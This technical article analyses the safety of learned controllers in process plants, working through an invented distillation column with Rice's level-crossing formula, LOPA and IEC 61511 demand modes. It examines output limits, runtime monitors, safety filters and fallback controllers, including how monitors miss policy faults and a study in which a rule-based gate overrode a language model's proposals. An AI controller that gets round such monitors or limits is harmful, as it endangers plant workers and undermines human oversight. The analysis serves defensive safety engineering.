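The most profitable operating point often lies next to a limit. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance*, the benefits of model predictive control, which uses a model of the plant to plan its next moves, come directly from keeping a process at its most profitable constraints. Howes and colleagues (2014), in *Implementing advanced process control for refineries*, write that better control can cut oscillations by a factor of three to ten, which lets a plant run closer to its "constraint limits or shutdown limits". They estimate that production typically rises by 2% to 10%. In Control Global's *Justify improved control via process economics* (2025), the control engineer Russell Rhinehart gives the example of a distillation column where steadier pressure lets operators move the pressure target towards the equipment's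 limit, so the column can handle about 25% more vapour.

There is a similar incentive to run the invented column at higher pressure. Vapour then condenses at a higher temperature, so the condenser needs less cooling water.

Standard reinforcement learning has the same incentive and, as Bloor and colleagues point out, doesn't guarantee that the finished policy will stay within the plant's limits. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) tested this on a simulated bioreactor that makes a natural colouring. The controller set the light and the nitrate feed to produce as much as possible within two limits, one on nitrate and one on the ratio of product to biomass. Its training included both limits, yet 82% of the simulated batches broke at least one of them. A model predictive controller broke them in 53% of batches, so the problem isn't limited to learned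 control. When the researchers tightened the limits by a safety margin, only 1% of the learned controller's batches broke the original limits. The final product concentration fell by less than 2%, from 0.169 to 0.166.

Neither limit was a trip setpoint. If they had been, even the 1% would mean two trips a year at a plant making 200 batches a year.

An engineer chooses the pressure target for a PID controller, and anyone can read it off the screen. A policy trained to save cooling water may determine the average pressure itself, and retraining can move that average closer to the trip point without anyone deciding to.

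### Counting the crossings

Suppose the column's pressure wanders around its average in a Gaussian (bell-shaped) pattern. Rice's formula, which appears in *Exact Variance and Fano Factor for Arbitrary Level Crossings* (2026), gives the average number of times a year that the pressure rises through the trip setpoint:

crossings per year = ν × e^(−m²/2)

Here ν is the number of times a year that the pressure rises through its average, and m is the distance from the average to the trip setpoint, in standard deviations. LibreTexts' *Frequency of Upcrossings* gives the same formula, with ν equal to one divided by the average period of the fluctuations.

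If the pressure rises through its average once an hour, ν is 8,760 a year. A margin of five standard deviations then gives 8,760 × e^(−12.5), or about 0.03 crossings a year. A margin of four gives about 2.9 crossings a year, and a margin of three gives about 97.

Suppose the column trips at 2.5 bar, its average pressure is 2.0 bar and the standard deviation is 0.1 bar. The margin is five standard deviations, so ordinary variation trips the column about once in 30 years. If an optimizer raises the average to 2.1 bar, the margin falls to four standard deviations and the column trips about three times a year, which is 90 times as often, even though all the instruments and code work as intended.

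Operators would first notice more frequent alarms. If the alarm is set to sound at 2.3 bar, the same change increases alarms from about two a week to three a day.

### Does steadier control cancel the effect?

A good controller reduces the variation as well as moving the average. If it halves the standard deviation, it can halve the distance to the trip and keep the same margin of five standard deviations. Muske and Finegan, in *Analysis of a Class of Statistical Techniques for Estimating the Economic Benefit*, give the rule that engineers use to estimate how far the average can move:

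change in average = (1 − new standard deviation ÷ old standard deviation) × (limit − old average)

For the invented column, that is (1 − 0.05 ÷ 0.1) × (2.5 − 2.0) = 0.25 bar. The new average would be 2.25 bar, and Rice's formula would still give 0.03 trips a year if the pressure crosses its average no more often than before. A faster controller may make the pressure fluctuate faster. If the pressure crossed its average three times an hour, the column would trip 0.1 times a year, which is still acceptable.

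The argument is much weaker for disturbances that don't fit the bell curve. Suppose that 20 times a year a surge, such as one caused by a sudden change in the feed, pushes the pressure up from its average. Most surges are small, and their sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 bar, so the number that reach the trip each year is 20 × e^(−margin in bar ÷ 0.1). The table is based on the assumption that no controller reduces the surges.

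| Operation | Average pressure, bar | Standard deviation, bar | Margin to trip, standard deviations | Trips a year, ordinary variation | Trips a year, surges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller | 2.00 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Higher average, same variation | 2.10 | 0.10 | 4 | 2.9 | 0.37 |
| Half the variation, same margin to the trip | 2.25 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.03 | 1.6 |
| Half the variation, same margin to the alarm at 2.3 bar | 2.15 | 0.05 | 7 | almost none | 0.60 |

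Halving the variation while keeping the margin at five standard deviations leaves the trips from ordinary variation unchanged, but surges now trip the column 1.6 times a year instead of 0.13. The company's argument works only if the policy shrinks the rare surges as much as the everyday fluctuations. The policy is less likely to shrink the surges, because it may have had few large ones to learn from.

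A more cautious company could leave the alarm where it was and keep the same number of standard deviations between it and the average. The company would give up 0.1 bar of the possible move and have about a third as many trips. It could also leave the average at 2.0 bar and accept steadier operation as the only benefit.

The smaller margin also depends on the policy staying in service. If operators switch it off and leave the average at 2.25 bar, the standard deviation may return to 0.1 bar. The trip point is then 2.5 standard deviations away, and the column trips about once a day. Spending 1% of the year in that state would add almost four trips.

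Engineers can correct Rice's formula for other distributions. *Level-crossing distributions of kinematic variables in multidirectional second-order ocean waves* (2022) does this for sea surface height, using an approximation that adjusts the bell curve for features such as lopsidedness. A similar correction for the column would need good estimates of those features, and it would be least reliable far from the average, where the trip point is.

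Plant data on this question are scarce. Published announcements about the learned controllers at Yokkaichi, Kawasaki and Fadhili don't compare trip counts before and after installation. The nearest evidence is Muske and Finegan's study of a 20-tray ethanol column with conventional controls and a minimum purity of 74%. Better control cut the standard deviation of the purity from 2.5 to 0.26 percentage points, and the average moved from 79.8% to 74.5%. The purity was below the minimum 4.2% of the time before the change and 4.3% after.

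This only weakly supports the argument for steadier control. The limit was on product quality, and the data cover four hours of the old operation and 90 minutes of the new, with a reading every two minutes, so the 4.3% represents about two readings. The limit was only about two standard deviations from the average, where surges matter far less than they do at five standard deviations. Even there, the bell curve would have predicted violations about 1% of the time before the change and 2% after it, well below the actual figures.

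### Less time for the operator

Moving the average pressure closer to the trip point can also weaken the layer before the trip, which is the operator's response to the alarm. Suppose the pressure rises by 0.02 bar a minute when the cooling-water valve closes. With the alarm at 2.3 bar and the trip at 2.5 bar, the operator has ten minutes after the alarm to cut the steam before the trip.

If the average moves to 2.25 bar, the alarm can't stay at 2.3 bar, because it would be one standard deviation away and would sound about 15 times a day. To restore the old margin of three standard deviations, the alarm has to move to 2.4 bar, which leaves the operator five minutes. If the company also uses the change to boil 25% more vapour, as in Rhinehart's illustration, the pressure rises roughly 25% faster and the operator has four minutes.

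The margin in standard deviations is the same as before, but the speed at which a closed valve raises the pressure does not depend on how steady the pressure was beforehand. If an operator needs eight minutes to hear the alarm, find the cause and cut the steam, the operator's response no longer qualifies as a layer before the trip. The team might still claim the response if the operator could act safely after the trip had failed, but would have to show that there was enough time.

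Without credit for the operator's response to the alarm, the safety function needs a risk reduction factor of 100 instead of 10, even if the loop still fails only 0.1 times a year. Bridges and colleagues report that most companies they deal with have no program for testing how people respond to critical alarms. A company that moves an alarm should test the operators' response with the new timing, whether or not it has tested them before.

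### High demand mode

Frequent trips also change how an analyst should calculate the accident frequency. Bridges and colleagues give an example in which the first protection layer faces ten demands a year and has a failure probability of 0.01, and the plant tests it once a year. The usual LOPA product is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 accidents a year.

The answer of 0.1 accidents a year is too high. With annual testing (T = 1), a failure probability of λ × T ÷ 2 = 0.01 implies a dangerous failure rate λ of 0.02 a year. The layer can't let through 0.1 accidents a year if it breaks down only 0.02 times a year and someone repairs it after each accident. The correct frequency is 0.02 a year, and the analyst should enter it as the initiating event frequency in place of the ten demands.

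King (2013), in *SIL Determination*, gives a formula for a function with a single channel, meaning no backup sensor or valve, that covers both cases:

accident frequency = λ × (1 − e^(−D × T ÷ 2))

The formula reduces to the usual product when D, the number of demands a year, is small. As D grows, the exponential term approaches zero and the frequency levels off at λ. With the numbers from Bridges et al., the formula gives a frequency of 0.0199 a year.

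Sources disagree about where high demand mode begins. Bridges and colleagues put the threshold at twice the test frequency, or two demands a year with annual testing. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) report in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* that the current edition of IEC 61511 puts it at more than one demand a year, whatever the test interval. They call the rule about twice the test frequency outdated and trace it to the 1998 edition of a related standard, IEC 61508. *Are Your SIFs in High Demand?* quotes a stricter rule from an American technical report, under which a function is in high demand mode if the average time between demands is less than two test intervals. With annual testing, that means more than one demand every two years.

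The disagreement hardly matters for LOPA. By King's formula, the usual product overstates the accident frequency by about 13% at 0.5 demands a year, 27% at one, 58% at two, and by a factor of five at ten.

Practitioners also disagree about how often the problem arises. exida's *Assumed 10 Demands Per Year* suggests that every company its writer knows would redesign a process before accepting ten demands a year. But King describes an oil and gas project where operators expected about 22 demands a year on a function protecting a flare drum, and specialists he consulted suggested that up to 10% of safety functions in the process sector may be in high demand mode. An optimizer that runs close to a trip point could increase that share.

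In high demand mode, the safety function's failure rate sets the accident frequency, and periodic testing helps much less. Kenexis explains that tests are too infrequent to find a fault before the next demand occurs. In one example, Lundteigen and colleagues calculate that keeping the usual approach would require 3.6 tests a year at two demands a year and 36 tests at 20 demands, which would be impractical and would wear out the equipment. They suggest crediting successful trips as tests, alongside regular testing.

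The hardware requirements also depend on the demand mode. A SIL 2 function may have a single channel in low demand mode, but it must tolerate one hardware fault in high demand mode. Raising the average pressure could therefore move a single-channel SIL 2 function into high demand mode, where it no longer meets the standard, even though nobody has modified it.

Suppose the invented column's safety function faces two real demands a year. The relief valve fails 1 time in 100 and the target is 0.00001 ruptures a year, so the function may fail dangerously at most 0.00001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, which is near the strict end of SIL 2 on the rate-based scale. The usual method of multiplying the demand rate by the failure probabilities would require the function to have a failure probability of 0.0005, which is SIL 3, so the correct method saves money. But the function in the original design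 still fails too often, at about 0.2 times a year. King's formula gives about 0.0013 ruptures a year for that design, 130 times the target.

### Recording the demand and checking it

A LOPA team should give these trips their own row, with an initiating event such as "pressure reaches the trip setpoint while the loop works as designed". Engineers reduce loop failures by repairing equipment or retraining the policy, but they can reduce these trips just by lowering the average pressure. If a disturbance such as a steam surge already has a row, the team should count the trips it causes in that row.

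The new row includes no credit for the operator's response to the alarm, because a pressure that has reached the trip point has already passed the alarm point. King likewise measures the demand rate after any alarm layers.

The team also has to decide how many trips were real demands. Many excursions would have turned back by themselves, and only those heading for a rupture belong in the calculation. Let E be the number of those a year. Loop failures that the operator misses add 0.01 a year, so if both causes share the column's target and demands are infrequent,

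risk reduction factor = 1,000 × (0.01 + E) = 10 + 1,000 × E.

With the original controller, the column trips about 0.17 times a year in total. With half the variation and an average of 2.25 bar, it trips about 1.7 times a year. The required factor rises from 27 to 180 if one trip in ten is a real demand, and from 12 to 27 if only one in 100 is. Engineers can't tell from the trip alone whether the demand was real, because the trip ends the excursion. They can replay each excursion in a simulator, as they would an operator takeover, and count doubtful cases as real demands.

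Before start-up there are no trips to count, so the demand rate has to be predicted, and the prediction can be badly wrong. exida's *The Unverifiable Demand Rate* warns that if demands come more often than the designers assumed, accidents can be nearly ten times as frequent as is tolerable, even though the safety function meets its specification. It recommends designing for at least one demand every ten years, or 0.1 a year. The column's original analysis assumed 0.01 a year, so this rule alone would raise the required risk reduction factor from 10 to 100.

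After start-up, the demand rate is much easier to check than the policy's failure rate. The 2003 text of IEC 61511 requires the risk assessment to record the demand rates it assumes, so the team should have a figure to compare against. If real demands on the column's safety function occurred 0.01 times a year, there would be a 1% chance of seeing one in the first year. A single real demand in that year is therefore good reason to reopen the analysis.

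The count should come from the control system's event log, because people report too few of these events. Bridges and colleagues regard any challenge to the last one or two protection layers as a near miss. They think companies should report 20 to 100 near misses for every accident involving a loss, but say they actually report about two.

Alarm records can give an earlier warning. At three standard deviations, Rice's formula predicts 97 alarms a year on the column. If the log shows 300, the pressure isn't behaving as the formula assumes, and the estimate for the trip is probably too low as well. Each entry should include the average pressure and the policy version, since a count made at 2.15 bar is a poor guide to operation at 2.25 bar. Unless output limits hold the average below a fixed pressure, the team would have to revise the row each time the policy moved the average closer to the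 trip.

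## Do output limits, monitors and fallback controllers justify a lower frequency?

A company that can't show how rarely its policy fails can instead restrict what a failure does to the plant. The simplest restriction is a fixed limit on the valve position.

### Output limits

On the invented column, a mechanical stop could prevent the cooling-water valve from closing past a certain point. Suppose the column holds a steady pressure with the valve 50% open in ordinary conditions, but needs it 75% open on the hottest day, with full steam and a fouled condenser. With a stop at 75% open, the condenser gets enough water whatever the network calculates, so the analyst can delete the row for a wrongly closed valve instead of looking for a frequency. Clause 8.2.2 of IEC 61511 allows this because the failure is no longer dangerous.

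The 75% stop also gives up much of the water that the policy was supposed to save. A stop at 60% saves more but leaves some risk. If the column needs more than 60% only on hot days, which make up 5% of the year, a policy that fails once a year at random times fails dangerously 0.05 times a year. But a policy that trained mostly on mild weather may well fail on those hot days, which would make the dangerous failure frequency higher than 0.05 a year.

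A limit in the control system's software is weaker than a mechanical stop because it doesn't restrain a broken valve and someone can edit it. At best, it prevents the loop failures caused by the policy. Hardware and people still cause 0.05 failures a year, and the clause keeps the frequency entered for the loop at about 0.09 a year.

If the policy also sets the steam flow, engineers have to check combinations. Low cooling water flow and full steam flow may each be safe when the other flow is normal, but unsafe together. Two valves have four combinations of extremes, and the 13 valves that the ENEOS system adjusts on its crude oil unit have 8,192. Checking only these combinations is enough if opening each valve always raises the pressure or always lowers it, which engineers would have to confirm.

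In a process that oscillates before it settles, a valve that swings between its limits in time with the oscillation can move the pressure further than a valve held at one limit. With a damping ratio of 0.2, for example, it can move the pressure about 3.2 times as far, so if holding the valve at either limit moves the pressure by 0.2 bar, the swings can move it by 0.64 bar. Limiting the valve's speed reduces this effect, provided the permitted speed is slow compared with the oscillation.

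In *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation* (2017), Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues calculate an ellipsoid that contains every state a linear plant model can reach under any sequence of permitted inputs. They then tighten the input limits until the ellipsoid no longer overlaps the dangerous states. In their two-input example, this cut one input's range by about 3% and the other's by 28%. They designed the method for hacked controllers, but it applies equally well to a neural network because the calculation doesn't depend on how the controller chooses its outputs. *Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering* (2021) adds a dynamic filter to the commands and calculates the states that the filter and plant can reach together.

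The method fails for a plant that is unstable without active control. Kafash and colleagues point out that the set of reachable states is then unbounded. A reactor that can run away while its coolant valve stays in one position needs active control, which fixed limits can't replace.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

A monitor can leave the policy unrestricted and switch to a conventional controller when the policy becomes dangerous. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture, or runtime assurance, and guidance from standards bodies and governments recommends this kind of supervision or fallback. According to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the high-performance controller needs no guarantees because the fallback controller and the switching module provide the safety.

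*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the switching condition exactly. Let D be the set of states from which the fallback controller can keep the plant safe, and let F(s, a) be all the states that could follow if the policy takes action a in state s. The monitor allows the action only if

F(s, a) ⊆ D,

meaning that the fallback could still cope with every possible next state. A monitor that waits until the pressure is already dangerous fails this test.

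On the column, a closed water valve raises the pressure by 0.02 bar a minute. Suppose a fallback PID controller needs five minutes to reopen the valve and restore condensation, during which the pressure rises another 0.1 bar. To keep the pressure below the trip setpoint of 2.5 bar, the PID controller must take over by 2.4 bar, or by 2.38 bar if the monitor checks only once a minute. If the column boils 25% more vapour, the threshold drops to 2.35 bar. A monitor can replace the fixed threshold with a calculation, made between control steps, of where the plant might go next. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this real-time reachability.

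An early threshold causes unnecessary handovers. By Rice's formula, ordinary variation takes the pressure to 2.38 bar about six times a year with the original average of 2.0 bar, and about 300 times a year with an average of 2.25 bar and half the variation. If 1 handover in 1,000 goes wrong, perhaps because someone has left the PID controller in manual, those 300 handovers add 0.3 dangerous failures a year, six times the policy's total allowance. The fallback controller should also restore the original pressure target, because it can't hold the pressure as steadily as the policy did.

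A larger set D would allow later switching. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to enlarge D for mobile robots by choosing among several fallback controllers according to the situation. The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. Without a minimum time on the fallback, the policy could close the valve again as soon as it regained control, and the two controllers would alternate.

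The monitor's miss rate has to include every policy fault that still leads to danger, even if the monitor detects it, because the monitor may switch to the fallback too late or the fallback may fail to recover the plant. The wrapper in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) preserves a fallback controller's proven ability to reach a goal, but reaching the goal doesn't rule out dangerous pressure along the way. A second copy of the network would be a poor fallback. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that copies of a learned component are vulnerable to the same design faults.

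A conventional controller running beside the policy is not always a fallback. *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller* (Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher, 2023) adds the outputs of the two controllers and describes the conventional one as a safety net. But if the PID controller outputs a 50% valve opening and the network subtracts 50 percentage points, the valve closes. The PID controller may correct this in time, but nothing takes the network out of the loop.

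### Safety filters

A safety filter leaves the policy in control and corrects its actions. At each step, it chooses the valve position u closest to the one the policy wants, among those that keep the plant in a safe set:

minimize (u − u_policy)², subject to h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(present state).

Here h is a barrier function, as in formal verification. To simplify the arithmetic, let h be the gap between the column's pressure and a filter limit of 2.4 bar, although a real filter would need a more complex function.

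Suppose the pressure is 2.3 bar, α is 0.1 and each step lasts a minute. The gap of 0.1 bar may shrink by at most 0.01 bar in the next minute. In the filter's plant model, the pressure rises by 0.0004 bar a minute for each percentage point that the valve is below 50% open. If the policy tries to close the valve completely, the predicted rise is 0.02 bar, so the filter holds the valve at 25% open, where the predicted rise is 0.01 bar.

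The filter's protection depends on the accuracy of that model. If a fouled condenser needs the valve 75% open to hold the pressure steady, the pressure at 25% rises by 0.02 bar a minute, twice the prediction. The filter opens the valve a little further each minute as the gap shrinks, but not far enough. If the policy keeps commanding the valve to close, the pressure passes 2.4 bar after about seven minutes and rises slowly towards the trip point at 2.5 bar.

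A faulty sensor has a similar effect. If the transmitter reads 0.1 bar low, the filter can hold the reading at 2.4 bar while the true pressure is 2.5 bar.

Sometimes no permitted action satisfies the condition, so a filter needs a fallback controller. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) describes a process-control design that accepts a learned action only if it meets stability and safety conditions. Otherwise, the design uses model predictive control or a stabilizing fallback controller.

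Jäger and colleagues warn that filters can also cause chattering, a rapid switching of the control action that could wear out the column's valve. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) bases its corrections on a cost model that is itself a neural network, so the company would then need evidence about two networks instead of one.

### How often do fallbacks take over?

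In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) counted interventions on a simulated distillation column. Every five minutes, a language model proposed purity targets for the conventional controllers. A rule-based gate copied the column's state, simulated the next 30 minutes with those targets and checked the result against nine limits. If the simulation broke a limit, the gate substituted the last targets it had accepted.

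The gate intervened 590 times in 250 runs. In 534 of those cases, the cause was a product specification set exactly on a safety limit, which made even a well-behaved operating point unworkable. An analyst who counted all 590 interventions as policy faults would therefore badly overestimate the fault rate. The gate was still useful, correcting 318 harmful proposals by Rosenthal's count.

The gate assumed that any disturbance in the feed would stay constant for the 30 minutes. It also checked each proposal separately, so it could miss the start of a slow decline and catch only the end. Its internal simulation was an exact copy of the simulated plant, so the test couldn't show how many faults the gate would miss on a real column that differs from its model.

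*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes software that tests a policy before it goes into service and then approves it, rejects it or abstains, in which case a conventional fallback controller runs the plant. In simulations of papermaking and of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant, 11.4% of episodes went to the fallback. Of the approved policies, 4.4% turned out to be unsafe. That share rose to 7.2% when conditions shifted by 10% from those in the tests, and to 19.4% when they shifted by 30%.

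By the same measure, PID control failed 22.3% of the time and robust model predictive control, the type used as the fallback, failed 11.2%. The measure includes product quality and recovery time, so these are not rates of dangerous failure, but they do show that a conventional controller can't be assumed to be safe.

In *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026) describe learned controllers that their company, Liveline Technologies, has run in automotive polymer production since 2023. A PID controller runs in parallel and takes over if the policy is unavailable, if its setpoints are out of range or if an operator overrides it. The PID controller took over while the company was changing models, and during an early deployment when the policy's setpoints went beyond what operators were comfortable with. Gu and colleagues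 report no safety incidents from learned control, but they don't give the number of takeovers. A range check would miss a dangerous setpoint inside the permitted range.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes 2022 trials on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings, in which the learned agent returned control to the existing system when none of its possible actions was safe. The trials show that handovers can work in service. To justify a lower frequency, an analyst also needs to know how many policy faults occurred and how many the monitor missed.

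### Counting the monitor once

Let p be the number of policy faults a year that would endanger the column without a monitor, m the fraction that the monitor misses, and q the number of other dangerous loop faults a year. Then

loop failures per year = p × m + q.

If the policy fails once a year, the monitor misses one in ten of these failures, and other faults occur 0.05 times a year, the loop fails 1 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15 times a year. The safety function then needs a risk reduction factor of 15, compared with 105 without the monitor.

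An analyst can instead enter the policy and the other faults as separate initiating events. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) discusses this approach for LOPA in general. The monitor, if it qualifies as a layer, then appears only in the policy's row, and the total is the same.

| Treatment of the monitor | Calculation | Loop failures per year | Risk reduction factor |
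|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 1 + 0.05 | 1.05 | 105 |
| Inside the initiating event | 1 × 0.1 + 0.05 | 0.15 | 15 |
| A layer against policy faults only | (1 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 1) | 0.15 | 15 |
| Wrong: a layer against all loop faults | 1.05 × 0.1 | 0.105 | 10.5 |
| Wrong: counted twice | 0.15 × 0.1 | 0.015 | 1.5 |

The double count is wrong because the 0.15 consists of policy faults that the monitor has already missed and other faults that it can't correct. For example, neither the policy nor a fallback controller can move a stuck valve. If the company relied on the figure of 0.015 and bought a safety function with a factor of 1.5, the column would rupture ten times as often as the company tolerates.

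Analysts make this mistake with conventional equipment. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined studies from British fuel depots after the 2005 Buncefield explosion. One company entered failure of the automatic tank gauge as an initiating event at 0.5 a year, then took credit for the same gauge's alarms, giving them a failure probability of 0.3. For that event, the credit would cut the frequency to 0.15 a year, even though a failed gauge can't sound its alarms.

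On the strict reading of clause 8.2.2, which Chambers and colleagues share, reducing the monitor's miss rate below about 4% would not lower the entered frequency any further with these numbers. If the monitor missed 1 fault in 100, the loop would fail 0.06 times a year, but the entry would still be about 0.09.

### What evidence does the monitor need?

The company has to support its claim that the miss rate is one in ten. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers have to design the switching rule for each use, so a supplier can't offer one failure probability for every plant.

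The monitor is much easier to test than the policy because engineers can create the demands themselves. On a test bench, they can replace the policy's output with a wrong valve position and see whether the fallback recovers the simulated column. If the monitor handles 29 independent, representative faults without a miss, its miss rate is at most 10% with 95% confidence.

The miss rate also has to include times when the monitor is broken. If the monitor fails silently once in ten years and the site tests it annually, it is out of action about 5% of the time. That leaves about 5% for missed faults, and demonstrating that rate requires 59 tests without a miss. The test faults have to resemble the policy's real faults, including late movements and growing oscillations.

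The site should control changes to the monitor's thresholds, plant model and bypasses as strictly as changes to the policy. If a change in operating conditions raised the monitor's miss rate from 0.1 to 0.44, the same proportional increase as in unsafe approvals under Jang and colleagues' 30% shift, the column's loop would fail 0.49 times a year.

The monitor also needs its own pressure transmitter and should run on separate hardware, so that a fault in the policy's inputs or computer doesn't also disable the monitor. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* describes a gasoline spill in which the overfill protection depended on the control system and failed with it. A mass or energy balance can catch some errors that comparing instruments with a model would miss. *BALLAST* (2026) uses a mass balance to detect cases where a plant model and the sensors agree with each other but not with the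 physics. On the column, engineers could compare the heat supplied by the steam with the heat leaving the column.

Another advantage of a simple monitor is that it can stay the same when the policy is retrained. Gu and colleagues report an average of 3.2 retraining cycles per product each quarter, with 78% of the retrained models passing their tests. That could mean ten new versions a year, each with little operating experience. A pressure threshold and a well-understood PID controller don't have to change with them, although the site should check that a new version doesn't fail in ways the old tests didn't cover.

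Much of this advantage disappears if the monitor depends on the learned controller's own uncertainty. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) sets the threshold for such a monitor on an electricity network by choosing what fraction of known critical states the fallback should cover. That fraction applies only to those states, so engineers would need to recalibrate for each new policy and for conditions unlike those in the calibration set.

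A well-tested monitor justifies a lower frequency, but the company still has to estimate how often the policy fails. After one year with no policy faults, the 95% upper limit on the policy's fault rate, p, is 3 a year. A monitor that misses one fault in ten reduces the loop's frequency from 3.05 to 0.35 a year, and the required risk reduction factor from 305 to 35. With this monitor, the loop stays at or below 0.1 a year if the policy has no more than 0.5 faults a year. The company could demonstrate that rate with six fault-free years, instead of the 60 it would need without a monitor. During those years, it would have to count every necessary takeover as a policy fault, even if the fallback worked perfectly.

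## Can a learned controller count as an independent protection layer?

Monitors and fallback controllers reduce the number of accidents that a policy causes, but a company may also want credit for the policy's ability to prevent accidents. If a surge of steam makes the liquid in the hypothetical column boil too hard, a policy that opens the cooling-water valve in time can prevent a rupture. A LOPA team might then want to assign that response a failure probability, as it does for the relief valve.

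Whether the team can count the learned controller as an independent protection layer depends on whether the policy caused the high pressure or is responding to a disturbance from elsewhere. A company could also train a separate network that protects the column but never controls it.

### The standard's limits on credit

Clause 9.3.2 of IEC 61511 lets an analyst claim a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for a protection layer in the BPCS. Clause 9.3.4 allows at most one such layer in a scenario if the BPCS started the event and two if it didn't. In a podcast for Kenexis, Marszal summarizes clause 9.3.4 as a limit of two things going through the BPCS, counting a BPCS failure that starts the scenario as one of them.

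His example is a fired heater, in which burning gas heats a liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst, so a safety function shuts off the fuel. Restarting the heater takes a long time and can disrupt the units downstream. Many plants therefore delay this shutoff and have the control system turn the burners down to "minimum fire", a flame too small to damage the tubes. The control system also displays an alarm if the tubes get too hot.

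If a failed pump stops the flow, the analyst may take credit for both minimum fire and the operator's response to the alarm. If the flow control loop fails, the analyst may take credit for only one of them, probably the operator's response, because minimum fire normally uses the same flow sensor as the failed loop.

Marszal says fault trees support this limit. Two layers that share only the control system's processor can together reduce risk by a factor of 100, but adding a third can't raise that to 1,000.

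Some companies allow less. According to Schaffer's *Improve Operations and Reduce Process Risk by Automating the Application of Knowledge*, the 2001 LOPA textbook described two approaches. Approach B resembles clause 9.3.4. Approach A gives the BPCS no credit if it started the event, and a total factor of at most 10 if it didn't. Schaffer reports that Approach A is becoming more common because not every control system is reliable enough, year after year, to justify a factor of 100. Companies also differ on whether an operator's response to a BPCS alarm uses up some of this credit.

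The limit affects the column if its pressure alarm reaches the operator through the control system's screens. When the policy wrongly closes the water valve, the BPCS has started the event, and the analyst may claim only one BPCS layer, the operator's response to the alarm. A company that also claimed the policy's monitor would exceed the limit unless it moved the monitor or the alarm to a separate system.

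### When the policy caused the event

Analysts cannot credit a control loop as protection against its own failure, so if a learned policy wrongly closes the water valve, its ability to reopen the valve does not count as a protection layer. According to a note to clause 9.3.2, the basic process control system (BPCS) may itself be the source of the demand.

A learned policy, unlike a broken transmitter, can recover by itself. It may produce a bad valve position from one odd set of readings and a good one from the next. The initiating event frequency already accounts for this, because the site counts only failures from which the policy didn't recover. Crediting recovery as a protection layer would therefore count it twice.

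The policy therefore fails the test of independence in this scenario, and more testing or better documentation can't change that.

### When the disturbance comes from elsewhere

If a steam surge starts outside the control system, the policy may be working normally when it arrives. The standard then allows a factor of up to 10 for the pressure loop, and the operator's response can count as the second BPCS layer. If the same control system runs the boiler and caused the surge, the analyst can credit either the pressure loop or the operator's response, but not both.

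The credit is valuable only if surges are fairly common. Suppose a surge that would rupture the column without any response comes once a year. The operator fails to stop it 1 time in 10 and the relief valve fails 1 time in 100, so the safety function needs

risk reduction factor = 100 × P,

where P is the probability that the pressure loop fails to contain the surge. With no credit, P is 1 and the factor is 100. With the maximum credit, the factor is 10, so the company can buy a SIL 1 function instead of SIL 2. If surges come once in ten years, the column needs a factor of only 10 without the credit. It already has that much protection against loop failures, so the company would gain nothing from claiming credit for the policy.

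A company that follows Approach A and counts the alarm as part of the BPCS would also gain nothing, because the operator's response already uses the whole allowance.

The factor of 10 is a maximum, and a layer must qualify for it. Marszal lists the other properties a layer needs, including a specific purpose, independence, and protection against tampering. The table shows how they apply to the policy and to a separate learned trip, a network that would read several instruments and shut off the steam if it predicted a dangerous pressure.

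| Criterion | Policy responding to a steam surge | Separate learned trip |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to the scenario | Weak, because its main task is to run the column cheaply | Yes |
| Independent of the cause and of other layers | Possible, if the surge began outside the control system | Possible, with its own sensors and steam valve |
| Dependable, failing at most 1 time in 10 | Unknown until engineers test it with surges | Unknown at first, but easier to test |
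| Auditable | Only if the site writes down the required response and tests it | Yes, although its reasons may be hard to trace |
| Secure against tampering | Harder, because engineers update it often | Easier, because few people need access |
| Under change control | Each retraining calls for new surge tests | Needs retraining less often |

Minimum fire is a specific rule, so a technician can test it by lowering the flow signal and watching the fuel valve move to its minimum position. A learned policy has no separate rule for surges, so the site has to write the required behavior as a test, such as "when the steam flow rises by 30% in a minute, the pressure stays below 2.5 bar", and repeat it for every new version of the policy.

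Marszal said in January 2025 that companies' documentation of such layers had been "hit or miss". He expected a forthcoming American standard, ISA 84.91.03, to require companies to document and test every instrumented layer they take credit for.

A policy that can both open the water valve and reduce the steam flow counts as only one layer, because an error in its estimate of the column's state may make both responses wrong.

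### How many surges does the policy have to handle?

A layer that fails 1 time in 10 has a 0.9ⁿ chance of handling n independent demands in a row. That chance is 5.2% for 28 demands and 4.7% for 29. The company therefore needs 29 successes in 29 demands, as it did for the monitor, to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is no higher than 0.1. If the policy misses one, the company needs 46 demands in total.

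At one serious surge a year, 29 successes take at least 29 years. Even a policy that deserves the credit may not handle all 29 surges. One that misses 1 surge in 20 has only a 23% chance of doing so.

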